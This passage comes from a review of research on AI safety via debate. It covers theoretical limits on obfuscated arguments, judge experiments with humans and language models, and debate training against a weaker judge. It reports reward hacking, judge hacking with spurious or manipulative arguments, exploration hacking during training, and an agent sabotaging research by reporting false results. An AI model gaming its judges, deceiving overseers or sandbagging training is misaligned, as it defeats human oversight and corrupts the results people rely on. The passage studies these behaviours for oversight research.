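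Sensitivity here is equivalent to ρ in the previous game. If the argument has d levels and Bob accepts a sensitivity of at most ρ at each, he catches a false answer with a probability of at least 1/ρ<sup>d</sup>. With three levels, 99 subclaims at each step and a ρ of 4, that probability is at least 1 in 64, and Bob would catch the falsehood in at least one of 300 debates about 99% of the time. Checking the whole tree would mean judging 970,299 claims. Unlike the 2025 guarantee, this one holds for each question separately, and an honest debater doesn't have to adapt to the opponent's strategy.

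Li and colleagues also prove that no game of this kind can do substantially better, because any method that learns about human judgment only by asking for verdicts on individual claims needs a number of verdicts that grows at least in proportion to ρ<sup>d</sup>. Sensitivity therefore determines which questions such debates can answer efficiently. For a single step in which 1,000 subclaims must all hold, ρ is 1,000, which confirms Barnes and Christiano's fear about large, fragile arguments.

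The limit applies only to arguments that debaters build by repeatedly splitting claims into subclaims, and only if nobody can exploit structure in how people reach their verdicts. Li and colleagues leave open whether Bob could avoid it by using his own ability to solve the problem. The honest side must still answer every subclaim correctly, so it can't rely on knowledge that an AI system can use but can't break down into steps.

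### A test with language models

None of this shows how often current systems fail to find flaws. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) tested a simple form of debate. One model proposed an answer to a problem and argued for it. A second copy of the model acted as critic and could agree or disagree, and a weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. The paper compared this with consultancy, in which the proposer argued for its answer without a critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. The judge could always see the problem and the proposed answer.

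They scored the judges by macro-F1. The F1 score for wrong answers combines the share of wrong answers that the judge catches with the share of rejected answers that are actually wrong. The judge gets a similar score for correct answers, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. This penalises a judge who approves everything. If 80 of 100 answers are correct, such a judge is right 80% of the time but has a macro-F1 of about 44%.

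The table gives the change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate. The last column, taken from a review of transcripts, shows how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked the answer themselves.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1, in points | Judge checked, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 99% → 98% |
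| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

Debate helped in the three pairings where the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and where the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's statements instead of testing them. The gain came mainly from rejecting wrong answers, with the share of wrong answers that judges approved falling by 7 to 10 percentage points in the three successful pairings.

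Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Neither condition occurred without the other, so the experiment also can't show whether one alone would be enough. Elasky and colleagues add that they can't cleanly separate the critic's advantage from more general differences in ability between the models.

The experiment is also a weak test of whether debaters can find the flaw in a false argument. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. A critic of a computer program can sometimes prove the program wrong with one input that makes it fail, which is much easier than finding one bad step in a thousand. Nobody trained the proposers to hide their errors, and Elasky and colleagues say the worry about obfuscated arguments doesn't directly apply to their set-up. Their results are good evidence that a capable critic can help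 a weaker judge with checkable tasks, but little evidence about the arguments that worried Barnes and Christiano.

### What a safety case would still need

In 2025, Buhl and colleagues described what else would have to be true before a developer could rely on debate. They sketched a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The danger is that the agent might sabotage the work, for example by reporting false results.

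One of their conditions is a debate protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments. They hoped that prover-estimator debate, then unpublished, would meet it. Relying on that protocol would make stability another condition, at least for the system to be useful. They offered no evidence that the relevant questions have stable arguments, and left that part of their diagram blank. They also pointed out that a debater might use one word in different senses in different subclaims. Cross-examination is designed to catch this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it.

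The people who judge the final claims must also be free of large systematic errors. The debaters must not engage in exploration hacking, which means holding back winning strategies during training so that they aren't reinforced, and Buhl and colleagues didn't know how to guarantee that they wouldn't. Training by debate would have to continue while the system was in use, to stop it becoming less honest. The setting must be one where a few bad actions can't do unacceptable damage, which Buhl and colleagues thought probably wouldn't be true of the most dangerous superhuman systems. They judged that the argument wasn't strong with current techniques, and wrote in the forum version that they weren't confident the holes could be patched.

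## Do judges side with the truth, and does training reward honesty?

An honest debater who finds the flaw in a false argument still has to get the judge to see it. Hobbhahn doubted that real judges would reliably see such flaws, and feared that training would reward deception. Researchers have since tested both concerns with human judges, AI judges and debaters trained to win.

The early results depended on what the judge could see. In 2022, short debates between people didn't significantly improve judges' answers to questions about a long text. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that debate helped when AI debaters could read a story hidden from the judge. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found that without a hidden text, debate wasn't consistently better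 than letting the judge answer alone. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first paper to show that training models to debate could make judges more accurate.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Hobbhahn's example of bias was a social group in 2020 hearing that Covid might have leaked from a laboratory. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested 34 judges with mainstream scientific views and 34 sceptics on 121 factual claims about Covid. In each session, a judge said whether a claim was true, questioned either two AI debaters or an AI consultant, and then answered again. The consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time.

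| Judges' views | Method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Across both groups, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Debate helped mainstream judges and sceptics by about seven points each. Rahman and colleagues emphasise that it helped mainstream judges most, citing final accuracy that was 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy, against 4.7 points for sceptics. That difference arises because consultancy made the mainstream judges less accurate.

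Debate was better at preserving right answers than at correcting wrong ones. Among judges who started out at least 70% confident, it led 13% of those with the right answer to switch to the wrong one, compared with 27% under consultancy. Of those who started with the wrong answer, 33% switched to the right one after debate, while the other two thirds stayed wrong despite hearing the truth defended. This gives some support to Hobbhahn's doubts about people who have strongly believed something false.

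But the study tests only part of his example. He was thinking of people who hide their doubts from their peers, but these judges worked alone and online. The claims also had answers that experts had checked against journal articles, while the laboratory question had no such answer in 2020.

### Judges who know very little

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total, using ten scientific and technological topics chosen because few people know much about them. The researchers first recorded what each person believed. About half began with a false general belief, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite answers to a more specific question, taking three short turns each.

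Among people who read a debate and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With only two answers to choose from, these judges began worse than guessing and ended only somewhat better, but debate corrected many more people than it misled. With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be chance. The debate figures come from one of the five experiments, not from all 507 people.

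Another group read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same topic. For example, someone who had read about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. If the debate had changed readers' underlying beliefs, it should have helped them with the new question too. Accuracy rose from 50.6% before the debate to 58.4% after it, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and the 95% interval for the later figure (49% to 67%) includes the accuracy expected from guessing. The data therefore don't support Carro and colleagues' claim that the benefit carried over.

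Irving and colleagues had suggested taking a vote among several judges, which looks promising. When Carro and colleagues combined individual verdicts into votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% after them. Letting judges discuss the debate with one another added nothing. Individual judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges. A developer might therefore discard the less confident verdicts, though in this experiment that would have meant discarding almost three quarters of all verdicts.

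Results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered the much smaller Gemma-3-4B's from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, possibly by chance. The larger models already knew most of the answers, which left the debaters little to add. Elasky and colleagues had likewise found that a critic helped only if it could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could.

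Carro and colleagues also instructed some AI judges to hold a false belief about the topic. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the right answer 13% of the time before the debates and 8% after. This may be weak evidence about stubborn people, because the researchers told the model both to answer from the assigned viewpoint and to change its mind if the debate gave good enough reasons. Rahman and colleagues got a much better result from AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs. Those judges were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

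### Judges who respond to rhetoric

Neither study deliberately gave one debater a rhetorical advantage. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, did so with detective stories. One AI debater accused the culprit, the other accused an innocent suspect, and both worked from the same evidence. In most of the debates, the researchers had a model rewrite one side's arguments to exploit one of four biases:

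- attachment to the first information one hears (anchoring)
- a preference for longer arguments
- a tendency to overlook logical fallacies
- trust in technical language

Each of 369 people judged one debate. The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used it, with a 95% interval of 2.9 to 14.2 points. The estimates for the separate biases ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. The highest estimate was for longer arguments, which also contained an extra supporting reason, so judges may have been responding partly to substance.

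Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the rewritten side and moved none of them away. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of rhetoric that had already worked on an AI judge, and rhetoric not selected this way would probably have a smaller effect. This makes the result a poor guide to ordinary debates. It is a somewhat better guide to debates between trained systems, because training also selects arguments that work on a judge, and does so over far more attempts.

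The order of speaking seemed to matter even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when that debater spoke second. However, the experiment used only four stories, and the same side always went first in each, so some of the gap may reflect which stories were easier.

These judges earned a bonus for naming the culprit, the kind of clear incentive Hobbhahn and Shah thought would help, but the rhetoric still swayed them. Judges who correctly identified the manipulated side voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the rest. Judges whose written reasons focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Liu and colleagues suggest having judges work through the evidence and counterarguments before deciding, but haven't tested whether this helps.

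### How debate can help a judge who is easy to sway

Carro and colleagues measured whether people judge better after a debate than before it. Liu and colleagues measured whether one side's rhetoric changes the verdict. A person can judge better after a debate and still be swayed by rhetoric. Suppose the honest side wins 60% of debates without such rhetoric, and using it raises a side's win rate by 8.6 points. The honest side would then win about 69% of debates if only it used the rhetoric and about 51% if only its opponent did.

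Liu and colleagues didn't test debates in which both sides used rhetoric equally well. In that case the effects might cancel out and leave the truth with its original advantage. They also didn't ask what people would have decided without a debate, so their results don't show that debate makes judges worse, despite the paper's title.

None of these experiments deliberately set a simple falsehood against a complicated truth, so Hobbhahn's worry about beliefs such as the one on tariffs remains largely untested. They also did not test self-interested judges, since no judge stood to gain from a wrong verdict.

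### Training a model against a weaker judge

A debater that practises for long enough might learn to find the truth, or might learn which rhetoric works. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, including Shah, trained a model to see which would happen. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), an AI judge scores a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more common. RLAIF is prone to reward hacking, where the model earns high scores by exploiting errors in the scoring instead of doing the task well.

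In the experiment, Alice solves a competition mathematics problem and Bob criticises her solution. A single model is trained in both roles. The judge is a weaker model that doesn't change during training. It reads both statements and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right. If six votes go her way, she gets a reward of 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. In the baseline, the same judge votes on Alice's solution without any criticism from Bob. A third version rewards Alice directly for correct answers. In the other two, the researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

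Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% without Bob, 74.7% with him and 77.3% when the reward was based on the true answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the first and last figures. The two-point gain is small, and the comparison uses three baseline runs, four debate runs and one run with true answers.

Without Bob, Alice's accuracy fell after its peak even as her reward kept rising, whereas with him it levelled off near its peak. Avoiding that fall matters more than reaching a slightly higher peak, because on a task where nobody has the true answers, a developer wouldn't know when to stop training.

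Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

(ad − bc) / √((a + b)(a + c)(b + d)(c + d))

Here a and b are the numbers of right and wrong answers the judge accepts, and c and d are the numbers of right and wrong answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores about 0. Suppose 75 of Alice's 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 70 of those and 10 of the wrong ones, which gives a coefficient of 0.58. If Alice learns to exploit the judge until it accepts 74 right answers and 22 wrong ones, her average reward rises from 0.80 to 0.96 although she is no more accurate, and the coefficient drops to 0.24. In the experiment, the coefficient declined steadily without Bob and held up for much longer with him.

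The researchers then weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and restricting it to very short verdicts. Without Bob, Alice quickly learned to exploit this judge. Adding Bob slowed the decline in accuracy, and letting Alice reply to him slowed it further. With her reply, training under the weakened judge produced almost the same accuracy as ordinary debate under the normal judge.

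### Which kind of honesty the training rewarded

In one test, Kenton and colleagues told Alice to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and she ended up about as accurate as usual, presumably because solving the problem was easier than defending a wrong answer. The same happened without Bob, so debate doesn't fully explain the result. Kenton and colleagues also call this a relatively mild test, and a model that had learned to deceive in pursuit of its own goals might be much harder to correct.

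Training also overrode the instruction in Bob's usual prompt to be an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions. He often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, because he earned reward only when the judge voted against Alice.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post with the same title as the paper, accept that Bob may lie, because a developer would keep only Alice's first answer. They compare Bob to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty. Their aim is more modest than that of Irving and colleagues, who wanted both debaters to be honest. But the same model plays both parts, so the training that makes it more accurate as Alice also makes it less honest as Bob. Kenton and colleagues didn't test whether Bob's habits show up when the model does other work.

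Another of their experiments is closer to Hobbhahn's flawed-physics example. The model playing Bob learned to say reasonably well whether Alice was right when they rewarded it for being correct, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing a weaker judge to the true verdict. They don't know whether the judge's verdicts were too erratic for Bob to learn from or too hard to change.

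### Critics that exploit the judge

The good results depended on limiting Bob to between 50 and 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, his criticisms grew much longer, he won on almost every problem, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. This is judge hacking, which means winning by exploiting the judge's systematic errors. Kenton and colleagues think it is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players. But a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

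Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained debaters on mathematics under a weaker judge. The answers became more accurate there too, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and the judge became less reliable. Both can happen together because a judge that unfairly rejects most solutions may still reject right ones a little less often than wrong ones, which is enough to train Alice to give right answers. Kenton and colleagues point out that Wells and colleagues used easier problems, which their model could mostly solve from the start, and restricted its reasoning. The experiments also used different models, so it's hard to say which difference mattered.

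It isn't clear that Bob needs training. The research group Arcadia Alignment, in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), imitated training by generating many answers and criticisms and selecting the ones most likely to win. Where overfitting to the judge's errors occurred, adding a critic reduced it, but selecting stronger criticisms made no measurable difference to accuracy. The main experiments covered only 28 questions, and selecting from a fixed pool can't reveal tactics that a model would develop over a long training run. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, using a critic that didn't train alongside Alice worked no better than using no critic.

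### When some verdicts are wrong

Hobbhahn expected that careless judges would mostly add noise. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* gives a reason to worry about even occasional errors. In its model, the debaters don't know at the start which arguments the judge will accept. For each new question, they propose a yes-or-no answer, argue about it and see the verdict, but they never learn the true answer.

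Let d be the largest number of wrong answers that the best non-random strategy might give if the judge never erred. The paper proves that if k verdicts are wrong, then on some problems every strategy gives a number of wrong answers at least proportional to k × d. In ordinary learning, where the learner sees the answers themselves, k wrong answers cause about k mistakes, plus smaller terms. So if d is 10, 100 wrong verdicts could cause on the order of 1,000 mistakes instead of 100.

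This is a worst case, with errors placed where they do the most harm and problems constructed to be difficult. It means that a low error rate among judges doesn't guarantee a low error rate in the model they train. But training with an imperfect judge can still work, and Alice improved under a judge that made many mistakes.

The paper also constructs a problem on which opposed debaters can keep giving wrong answers half the time, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. It suggests that developers explore cooperation more. But the cooperating debaters in the proof both want to learn the right answer, and debate sets AI systems against each other because developers can't assume the systems want this.
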